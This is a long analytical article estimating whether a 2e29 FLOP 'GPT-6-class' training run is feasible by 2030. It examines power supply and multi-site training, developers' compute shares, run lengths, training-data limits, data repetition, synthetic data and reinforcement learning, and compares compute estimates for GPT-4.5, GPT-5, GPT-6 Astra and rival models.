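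The simplest way to link sites is to split each batch of training data among them. Each site processes its share, and then the sites exchange and combine their proposed adjustments to the model before the next batch begins. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, and in 2025 Nvidia tested the approach with a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart.

The 2024 study concluded fairly quickly that distance would not be a serious obstacle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) gave a much more concrete design. It identified 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the US, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and placed a hypothetical data center beside each one. Together the sites would draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million GPUs, connected by a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. They could complete a run of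 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation.

The design works if the sites can exchange their adjustments quickly compared with the time they spend computing.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2,000 trillion |
| Tokens per batch | 1.1 billion |
| Number of batches | 1.8 million |
| Computing time per batch, for a 100-day run | 4.8 seconds |
| Time for a signal to travel the ring | 0.024 seconds |
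| Time to send adjustments for 72 trillion parameters | 0.19 seconds |

The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the computing time. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last at most five days longer. Each connection would need to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

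The weak point is the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated from the results of Bergsma and colleagues to get a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, but it gives the largest batch used for DeepSeek-v3 as 63 million. With the 60 million tokens assumed in 2024, the sites would spend only 0.26 seconds computing each batch, so an exchange of 0.22 seconds would nearly double the length of the run. More fibre would reduce the delay, as would exchanging some of the adjustments while the chips are still computing the rest. Even so, the claim that distance adds almost no time depends on batches far larger than DeepSeek's.

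The 2025 design would use 10 GW for only a quarter of a GPT-6-class run, while the 2024 study estimated that a whole one would take 6 GW. The difference is partly due to the 2025 design's shorter run. Most of the rest is due to hardware, since the 2025 design uses Nvidia servers that were already on sale. By Epoch AI's figures, these deliver about 1.6 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the H100, compared with the fourfold gain the 2024 study projected by 2030. With that fourfold gain, the same 10 GW could complete a run of 2e29 FLOP in about five months.

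Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses and to spread a run widely only when they can't get enough power in one place. Spreading a run out requires long connections that can fail, more complicated software, and dealing with many permitting authorities. A future training method might also need more communication than distant sites could handle. But utilities are often reluctant to commit to a single enormous customer, and US requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months. Reinforcement learning makes distance less of a problem, because separate sites can generate a model's attempts at tasks with little communication between them. Multi-site training is best seen as a fallback, but with that option, a shortage of 5 GW sites would not by itself stop a GPT-6-class run.

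### The share one developer gets

The assumption that one run could use 26% of all AI capacity is harder to defend. It starts from a 33% share for the leading company, which came from an estimate of Google's chips at the start of 2024. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With a 15% share instead of 33%, a developer would have 3.6 GW for its run in 2030, less than half of the 8 GW in the study.

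The second part, that a company would put 80% of its chips into the run, assumes that developers use as much compute to serve users as they used to train the current models, and that training compute grows fourfold each year. Serving users then takes one unit of compute for every four spent on new training, which leaves 80% for training. This leaves out experiments, which are a large part of what AI companies do. In a 2025 white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving users each account for about a third of AI power demand.

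Spending data also suggest that the 80% assumption is too high. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts final runs at about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 80%, because they are shares of a year's spending, while the 80% is a share of the chips in use during the run. For example, a run that used 40% of a company's research chips for three months would also come to 10% of the year's total. But if OpenAI's final runs that year had used 80% of its research chips, they would all have had to fit into about six weeks to come to 10%.

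A developer that had 15% of AI capacity and put half of it into one training run would use 7.5% of the total, or only a little over 2 GW in 2030. That share is well below the 16% to 40% that the 2024 study allowed for.

The leading developers' share is growing, though. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gave an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would have about 80% within five years, and each could then exceed the 33% in the study. This trend is probably the best defence of the original assumption, but it also means that much of the growth would be a one-time gain from taking over other users' capacity.

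### The length of the run

Developers have a reason to keep training runs short, because chips and algorithms keep improving. A company that starts a two-year run today may lose to one that waits a year, uses better chips and methods, and finishes at the same time. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculated that runs longer than 14 to 15 months would not be worthwhile. Using newer estimates of progress, Epoch AI lowered the limit to about nine months. It also found that runs were lengthening by 1.4x a year and would reach that limit around 2027.

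The 6 GW estimate is based on a 216-day training run, which is within that limit but longer than recent runs have reportedly been. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. GPT-6 Astra's run reportedly lasted 90 to 120 days. The white paper with EPRI projects that runs will lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year through 2030, down from 26% to 50% in the past.

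Shorter runs need more power. A GPT-6-class run would need about 17 GW if it lasted 72 days, as Llama's did, and 20 GW if it lasted 60 days. A developer short of power could accept a longer run, and one that badly wanted the larger model probably would, but it would wait longer for each new model and tie up its best chips in the meantime.

Epoch AI's later projections are somewhat less favourable than its first. The EPRI white paper projects that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, but the analysts did not model whether anyone could supply that much. *AI in 2030* projects about 1e29 FLOP and 10 GW if trends continue, which is half the compute of the 2024 projection and more than one and a half times the power. The compute and power figures come from separate extrapolations, but shortening runs from seven months to two would produce a gap of about this size.

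### From feasible to likely

Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that runs of 2e29 FLOP would "likely be feasible" by 2030, and elsewhere in the study called them very likely possible. The study's ranges support a weaker claim. For linked sites, Epoch estimated that power would allow runs of between 2e28 and 2e30 FLOP, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 2e29. Unless the distribution is lopsided, the odds that power would allow a GPT-6-class run are about even. The run would also need enough chips and data, which lowers the odds a little further. "Likely" is still defensible if developers build power plants beyond what utilities had forecast, a possibility the study left out of its numbers.

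"Feasible" also means only that a developer could do the training run if it decided to. The analysts explicitly set aside whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. *AI in 2030* calls investment the largest uncertainty and acknowledges that runs above a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by 2030.

In a separate 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argued that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, and are more likely to pay for a tenfold step, see what it earns, and then decide on the next one. Each step also takes longer to build than the last. A developer can buy tens of thousands of GPUs in about half a year, but a very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. On that basis, a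 trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on current trends would arrive around 2035. The delay applies to a company's total stock of chips, so training runs could keep growing at 5x a year for another year or two if they used a larger share of it.

To finish a seven-month run by the end of 2030, a developer would have to start it by about June of that year. Given the building times above, it would need to commit to the site and the power plant between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and any new chip factory the run depended on would need approval by mid-2026.

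## Is there enough training data?

Training data had the widest range of estimates among the four limits in Epoch AI's 2024 study. Most of that uncertainty is about how much data will be available, because the amount needed follows from a fairly simple formula.

### Why data has to grow with compute

The standard scaling law, known as Chinchilla after a 2022 DeepMind model, splits a model's loss into three parts:

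loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other values to the results of many small runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data.

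A developer that enlarged only the model would shrink the second term and be left with the third. The two exponents are similar, so the best use of a larger budget is to raise N and D at about the same rate. Compute is 6 × N × D, so each then grows with the square root of compute. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter:

tokens = √(20/6 × compute)

For GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP, this gives about 8 trillion tokens and 400 billion parameters. For 2e29 FLOP, it gives about 820 trillion tokens and 41 trillion parameters, 100 times as many of each.

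### How much data exists

Most supply estimates start from the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper's estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Epoch AI's 2024 study rounds this to 500 trillion. Its summary gives the figure in words, but the calculation uses tokens.

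Epoch AI calculated that a single pass through all of that text would support a compute-optimal run of about 8e28 FLOP, or 40% of a GPT-6-class run. It expected the web to grow by half by 2030, which would provide almost enough text for the full run. But Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model worse.

Images and video could add a similar amount. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It assumed 22 tokens per image or second of video, for a total of roughly 400 trillion tokens. Audio would add another 50 to 100 trillion. Token counts are an unreliable measure of this data, because a less efficient encoding would produce dozens of times more tokens from the same images. It is also unclear how much training on images improves a model's language or reasoning,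 and Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little research on this.

With all these sources and several passes through the data, Epoch AI estimated that there will be 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. To illustrate the high end, the analysts started with 6 quadrillion tokens of text and visual data, doubled it for growth by 2030, removed 80% as low quality, and assumed the model would train on the rest ten times. This calculation counts all ten passes equally, so repetition raises the top of the range tenfold.

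Other sources look less promising. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, and the data is split among competing companies. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing full-time for a year would produce about 70 trillion words, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

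### When was text supposed to run out?

The first date predicted for running out of high-quality training text has already passed. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* projected that developers would use up this text before 2026, most likely in 2024. The analysts counted only about 10 trillion high-quality tokens because they assumed that roughly half of such data had to come from curated sources like books and scientific papers.

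Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from several passes through the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens and moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. They expected the largest runs to use about 5e28 FLOP by then. The date would come a year earlier if developers moderately "overtrained" their models, by training smaller models on more data to make them cheaper to run.

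Disclosed datasets have grown more slowly than this forecast assumed. The largest in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. In 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. That is about 1.5x growth a year, compared with the 2.7x that Epoch AI measured for earlier language models. But the leading American developers keep their dataset sizes secret and could be using far more.

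### Why sparse models need more data

The 820 trillion token figure is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small fraction of theirs. The ratio of total to active parameters is called sparsity.

| Model | Tokens | Active parameters | Sparsity | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 1 | 39 |
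| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 31 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 670 |

The parameter counts for the two sparse models come from *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on another Chinese model, and from DeepSeek. According to Kimi, the later Kimi K3 is even sparser, activating 16 of its 896 experts at a time.

A 2026 forecast of future model sizes assumes that a dense model does best with 40 tokens per parameter, a model with a sparsity of 8 with 120 tokens per active parameter, and one with a sparsity of 30 with 240. The loss formula suggests that the best ratio rises because a sparse model can store many more patterns than a dense one trained with the same compute, so its size limits it less. Lack of data then accounts for more of the remaining loss, which makes extra tokens more valuable. Each expert is also trained on only the tokens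 that the network sends to it.

DeepSeek's numbers fit this reasonably well. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 1e25 FLOP, half as much as GPT-4. With that much compute, the 20-token rule gives less than 6 trillion tokens and the 240-token rule gives about 20 trillion. DeepSeek used 33 trillion, so sparsity would explain most of the difference between 6 trillion and the actual figure. The rest may be deliberate overtraining.

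### The projected shortfall

The same forecaster assumes that a developer can gather at most 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. This is far below most of Epoch AI's range, but that range includes repeated passes over the same data. For text alone, the two estimates are compatible, since half of 200 trillion is 100 trillion, and 10% to 40% of 510 trillion is 51 to 204 trillion.

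If the largest pre-training runs grow to 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031, as the forecaster expects, demand soon outgrows this supply.

| Year | Tokens wanted | Shortfall | Passes through the data | Increase in model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 350 trillion | 1.75x | 1.3 | 1.3x |
| 2028 | 900 trillion | 4.5x | 2.1 | 2.1x |
| 2030 | 2,000 trillion | 10x | 3.1 | 3.1x |
| 2031 | 3,000 trillion | 15x | 3.9 | 3.9x |

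The last two columns use a rule of thumb for coping with a data shortfall, in which the developer repeats the data and enlarges the model, each by a factor equal to the square root of the shortfall. With unlimited data, the 2031 model would have 12 trillion active parameters and train on 3,000 trillion tokens. With a 15-fold shortfall, it would have about 48 trillion active parameters and pass through 200 trillion unique tokens 3.9 times. Compute stays the same because the model is 3.9 times as large but trains on 3.9 times fewer tokens in total.

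Much of the 15-fold shortfall comes from the assumed sparsity. A dense GPT-6-class model at 20 tokens per parameter would be short by only a factor of four. A developer could choose a less sparse model when data is scarce, but it would give up some efficiency, since the forecaster treats a sparsity of 30 as equivalent to six times more compute. The forecaster also guesses that the 2028 shortfall would reduce the gain in effective compute between 2026 and 2028 from 30-fold to about 20-fold.

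### Repeating data

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small models for up to 16 passes over the same text, then compared them with models trained once on fresh text to work out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. Each token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

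In a separate set of runs on a billion unique tokens, repeated tokens were worth 0.59 to 0.81 times as much as fresh ones after four passes, with the lower values for larger models. At those rates, four passes through 200 trillion tokens would be worth 550 to 690 trillion fresh tokens. That is most of what a dense GPT-6-class model would need, but about a quarter of what a very sparse one would need.

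Lovelace and colleagues tested how to divide compute between repeating data and enlarging the model. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, a developer who treated repeated text as new would train a 700-million-parameter model for ten passes. A 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes did much better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the ten-pass model. The ten-pass model also did worse than a smaller one trained for eight passes with half the compute.

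The square-root rule gives almost exactly the winning combination in that test. In two tests with smaller budgets, though, the best model tried took five passes, while the rule gives about three. Chai and Xiong's results also support more repetition than the rule does. They found that the best model size and number of passes grow at about the same rate until five or six passes, after which more compute makes the model worse.

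If the proportions in Chai and Xiong's experiments held for 200 trillion unique tokens, that point would come at around 4e29 FLOP, about twice the size of a GPT-6-class run. This is encouraging, but it extrapolates from a pool of only 500 million tokens, which is 400,000 times smaller. The experiments also used dense models, and the harm from repetition grew with the number of parameters. If total parameters matter more than active ones, repetition would harm a model with a sparsity of 30 over 30 times as much as its active parameter count suggests.

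Researchers also disagree about how to use extra compute once repeating data starts to hurt. Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer passes over the data, while *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that the best model size eventually stops growing. The square-root rule seems reasonable for the few passes that most of the forecast requires, but is at best a rough guide for a 15-fold shortfall.

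Developers can get more out of repeated text by training differently. Lovelace and colleagues reduced the harm from repetition by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a setting that continually pulls parameters toward zero. Chai and Xiong found that repeats should be spread out, because replaying one chunk of data several times in a row raised the loss considerably.

### Synthetic data

A developer can also have a model write new training text or rewrite existing text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten web text and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no better than natural text,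 and newly generated "textbooks" by themselves were clearly worse.

The speed-up is probably smaller for a leading developer. Kang and colleagues used an unfiltered web crawl as their natural text, so some of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad writing, which developers already filter out. The benefit also shrank for larger models. The method still depends on natural text, which makes up two-thirds of the mixture and is the source for the rewritten third. At that ratio, 200 trillion natural tokens would become 300 trillion.

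Developers already use synthetic data. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Kimi's developers rewrote factual documents piece by piece and turned mathematical texts into study notes, instead of just repeating the same text in training. NVIDIA lists synthetic generation among the data sources for a 2026 model trained on more than 20 trillion tokens.

The main danger is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose the variety of human writing. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, mixing synthetic data into the training set can leave an error that more data cannot remove, while training in two separate stages avoids it. Experiments with language models are less worrying. Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rewritten text but saw signs of it with textbook mixtures. *Characterizing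 Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that modest shares of synthetic data are safe for models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and that the safe share rises slowly with model size. This appears to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate less.

Generating good synthetic data could also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI considered a developer that uses an existing model to write all the training data for a new model trained with ten times the compute. The older model has about a third as many parameters, but it has to reason step by step to write well enough, which multiplies the compute needed for each token by ten. Writing a token then takes about as much compute as training the new model on it, so the total doubles. With a fixed number of chips, the training run could be only half as large.

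### Reinforcement learning environments

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text, because the model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on problems containing only tens of millions of human-written tokens, from which the model generated trillions more. To train agents, developers build environments where a model can use tools and complete tasks. Kimi K2 trained in both real and artificial environments. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3's developers ran this stage in 51 million isolated virtual machines, though many of those may have hosted repeated attempts at the same tasks.

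This method comes closest to replacing unique text for skills like programming and mathematics, since software can check solutions that no person has written. It is less useful for learning facts or for tasks whose answers are hard to judge. Developers also need a steady supply of hard problems with checkable solutions, which Epoch AI expects to become especially valuable. The method still starts from a model trained on text, 15.5 trillion tokens in K2's case.

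Developers are already moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but this only partly eases the text shortage. Because data needs grow with the square root of compute, halving pre-training compute reduces the tokens needed by only about 30%. A developer that split the compute for a GPT-6-class run evenly between the two stages would still need about 580 trillion tokens for a dense model, or 2,000 trillion for a model with a sparsity of 30.

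## How much compute did GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra use?

The growing role of reinforcement learning also helps explain why OpenAI's training compute stopped growing 100-fold with each version. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably used about ten times GPT-4's compute, nearly all of it for pre-training. GPT-5 followed six months later and probably used less than GPT-4.5. In September 2026, OpenAI returned to larger runs with GPT-6 Astra, which used perhaps 40 to 90 times GPT-4's compute. These are outside estimates, because OpenAI has not published the figures.

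### GPT-4.5

Two former employees said that OpenAI had meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but that it never showed a large enough improvement across the board (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). The lower number suits the model's size, because a tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4 is about half a generation on a logarithmic scale, where a full generation is a 100-fold increase.

The tenfold figure has some support from inside OpenAI. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for another "10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one was big enough. Interconnects' newsletter post *GPT-4.5* gets the same factor by assuming five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data.

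Epoch AI's estimates vary more. In its study of OpenAI's spending, it assumed that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, that comes to 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP, or 6 to 29 times GPT-4. But its list of models above 1e25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4e25, about three times GPT-4, apparently based on benchmark scores. The hardware estimate seems more trustworthy because it draws on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, though it could be too low if some of the clusters were elsewhere. Ten times GPT-4, or 2e26 FLOP, is a reasonable working figure.

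GPT-4.5 disappointed many users. Kahn reports that it clearly beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on general knowledge questions, but that early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than smaller reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. It also cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. OpenAI's technical paper called it "not a frontier model", but the company deleted that line hours later.

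There is only weak evidence for some commentators' conclusion that larger pre-training runs had stopped improving models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with compute from Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicts for ten times GPT-4's compute. But the trend reflects compute alone, and OpenAI also had two years of better algorithms, which should have put GPT-4.5 well above it. The comparison shows that more pre-training still helped, though it may have helped less than before. GPT-4.5's more obvious problem was that developers had found a way to improve models with much less compute.

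### Why GPT-5 was smaller

Post-training became a way to improve models with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) dates this change to around September 2024, when developers began using new techniques to train reasoning models. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

Tripling post-training also took far less additional compute than tripling pre-training would have, because post-training used so little to begin with. If a model uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for post-training, tripling pre-training raises the total from 101 units to 301, while tripling post-training raises it to 103.

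Epoch AI estimated that new post-training techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the better techniques, a developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it depends on the benchmark. The saving is probably smaller for factual knowledge, which a model acquires mainly in pre-training and which was GPT-4.5's strength.

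OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. A larger model takes more time and compute to run through practice tasks, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more post-training data to do it well. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

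OpenAI also lacked the chips for another 100-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed about 800,000 H100s for months. Even a run half that size, at 1e27 FLOP, would probably have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, leaving too few for experiments and for serving users. Josh You also pointed out that a 100-fold increase every two years requires a developer's computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Growth in training compute would therefore have slowed even without reasoning models.

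GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it is unclear how much less. Epoch AI gives no figure, though it notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-5 was typical of these models, it used less than about 6e25 FLOP.

### Why the saving was temporary

Scaling up post-training adds little to total compute only while post-training is a small part of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. Tripling it from there would double the compute for the whole run, and each later tripling would nearly triple the total.

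Developers scaled up reinforcement learning quickly. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote on SemiAnalysis that the major developers were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning, with major gains in capability as a result, while still refining pre-training.

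In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this phase to last not much more than another year. It predicted that GPT-6 would use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It also warned that growth might not resume so easily, because developers could run short of good pre-training data or of environments for reinforcement learning. The comparison could also depend on whether the total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

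### GPT-6 Astra

The prediction was almost certainly right. OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Stratechery that it was the first to use more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the hardware was Grace Blackwell systems, the generation after the H100, in a post quoted by PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

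PC Gamer's article at one point describes the hardware as 100,000 "server racks", which can't be right. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kW, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million GPUs and draw 14 GW. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 had about 1.1 GW of power.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for Astra's training compute, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so the only practical way to estimate its compute is from the hardware. Each Grace Blackwell GPU peaks at about 2.5e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, two and a half times the speed of an H100, and about 5e15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, 100,000 of them would have a combined peak of 2.5e20 FLOP/s, or 1e20 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. Over 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds, that comes to about 8.6e26 FLOP. With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it would be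 about 1.7e27 FLOP.

Of these inputs, only the number of GPUs comes from OpenAI. The next table shows how much the others matter.

| Length of run | Utilisation | 16-bit total (FLOP) | 8-bit total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 25% | 4.9e26 | 9.7e26 |
| 100 days | 40% | 8.6e26 | 1.7e27 |
| 120 days | 40% | 1.0e27 | 2.1e27 |

The length of the training run is poorly documented. Infobae reports 90 to 120 days but names no source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion can't confirm that length, because it was calculated by multiplying 100,000 GPUs by the hours in the run and a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.

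Other dates fit a run of about 100 days but would also fit a longer one. *GPT 6*, a page that tracks news about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was training what he thought would be the world's best model at its site in Abilene, Texas. The page identifies this model as GPT-6, though Altman did not name it. A 100-day run already under way then would have ended by late June, leaving at least ten weeks for further training and testing before the release. A five-month run that began in early March would have ended in early August, which would also have left some time for that work.

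Utilisation could well be below 40%. In an analysis of other developers' costs, Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks. Hardware faults are also more likely to interrupt a run on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs than on a smaller one.

Post-training raises the total. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) writes that OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the company used the 100,000 GPUs for pre-training, so reinforcement learning would be extra. If it took as much chip time as pre-training but ran at half the utilisation, it would add 50%, for a total of 1.3e27 to 2.6e27 FLOP on the assumptions in the middle row. OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the compute, so the calculations below use the middle row without this addition, or about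 43 to 86 times GPT-4's compute.

These figures also bear on a forecast by You, who told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no pre-training run to reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027. OpenAI either came close to that scale with Astra or passed it some months earlier than he expected.

### Rival models

OpenAI did not always have the largest training run, as this table of other developers' models shows. Most of the table's figures are rough, like those for OpenAI's models.

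| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 2e26 | 10 | hardware and OpenAI's stated aim |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 4.6e26 | 23 | hardware and xAI's statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 5e25–2e26 | 2.5–10 | comparison with similar models |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5e26 | 25 | hardware and xAI's statements |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | less than GPT-4.5 | under 10 | Epoch AI's judgement |
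| Claude Mythos (2026) | about 1e27 | 50 | Anthropic's likely chip capacity |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | about 1e25 | 0.5 | parameters and tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 9e26–1.7e27 | 43–86 | hardware |

Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP. In late September 2026, nearly three weeks after Astra's release, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in its summary of findings. Epoch AI had probably not added an estimate for Astra, since only fairly pessimistic assumptions would put Astra below 5e26 FLOP.

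Comparing the Grok 4 and Astra runs in chip-hours avoids guessing the number format and utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, at a cost of about $490 million, though it warns that xAI's statements are often vague. For Astra, 100,000 GPUs running for 100 days give 240 million GPU-hours. Each of those GPUs is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the total is about 600 million H100-hours, 2.4 times as many as Grok 4. If OpenAI got as many operations out of each H100-hour as xAI did, Astra took about 1.2e27 FLOP, near the middle of the range above.

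Anthropic's Claude Mythos may have used just as much compute. One forecaster estimated that Anthropic could have used about 300 MW of chips, which would deliver 4e20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. Running them for three months at 40% utilisation would give 1.3e27 FLOP. This is an estimate of what Anthropic could have used, which is much weaker evidence than a known cluster size. The same forecaster thinks OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5, an earlier 2026 model, on a similar scale. If so, Astra could be OpenAI's largest run only if its true compute is toward the upper end of its estimated range.

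The biggest gap in the comparison is Google's training compute. Epoch AI's list of large models includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only as probably exceeding 1e25 FLOP. Google has more than enough chips for a training run the size of Astra's, so one of its later Gemini models could hold the compute record without outsiders knowing.

As with GPT-4.5, a very large training run did not make Grok 4 the best model. Transformer notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributed this to xAI trying to "brute force" its way forward with money while rivals worked on their algorithms. For a while, the largest training runs did not produce the leading models, so compute for the largest runs could grow 5x a year while compute for the leading models barely grew.

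### Distance from a GPT-6-class run

GPT-6 Astra used between 1/230 and 1/115 of the 2e29 FLOP in a GPT-6-class run. By the forecasters' measure, it isn't quite GPT-5-class, which would take 2e27 FLOP. If version numbers still rose by one for every 100-fold increase in compute, Astra would be between GPT-4.8 and GPT-5.

The 2024 projection was for 2030, so Astra's size does not refute it. The growth rate is a better test. OpenAI's largest run grew by about 3.0x to 3.6x a year in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra. Growth of 4x a year would have produced a run of 2.5e27 FLOP by September 2026, and 5x a year a run of 5.3e27 FLOP. These runs would be three to six times Astra's size. OpenAI is behind the trend that forecasters extrapolated, but the gap is small compared with the projected 10,000-fold growth.

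To release a GPT-6-class model by the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to multiply the compute of its largest training run by about 3.0 to 3.5 each year after Astra, which is nearly the same as its growth rate since GPT-4. If it kept exactly to that past rate, it would reach 2e29 FLOP between spring 2030 and autumn 2031, depending on which estimate of Astra's compute is right.

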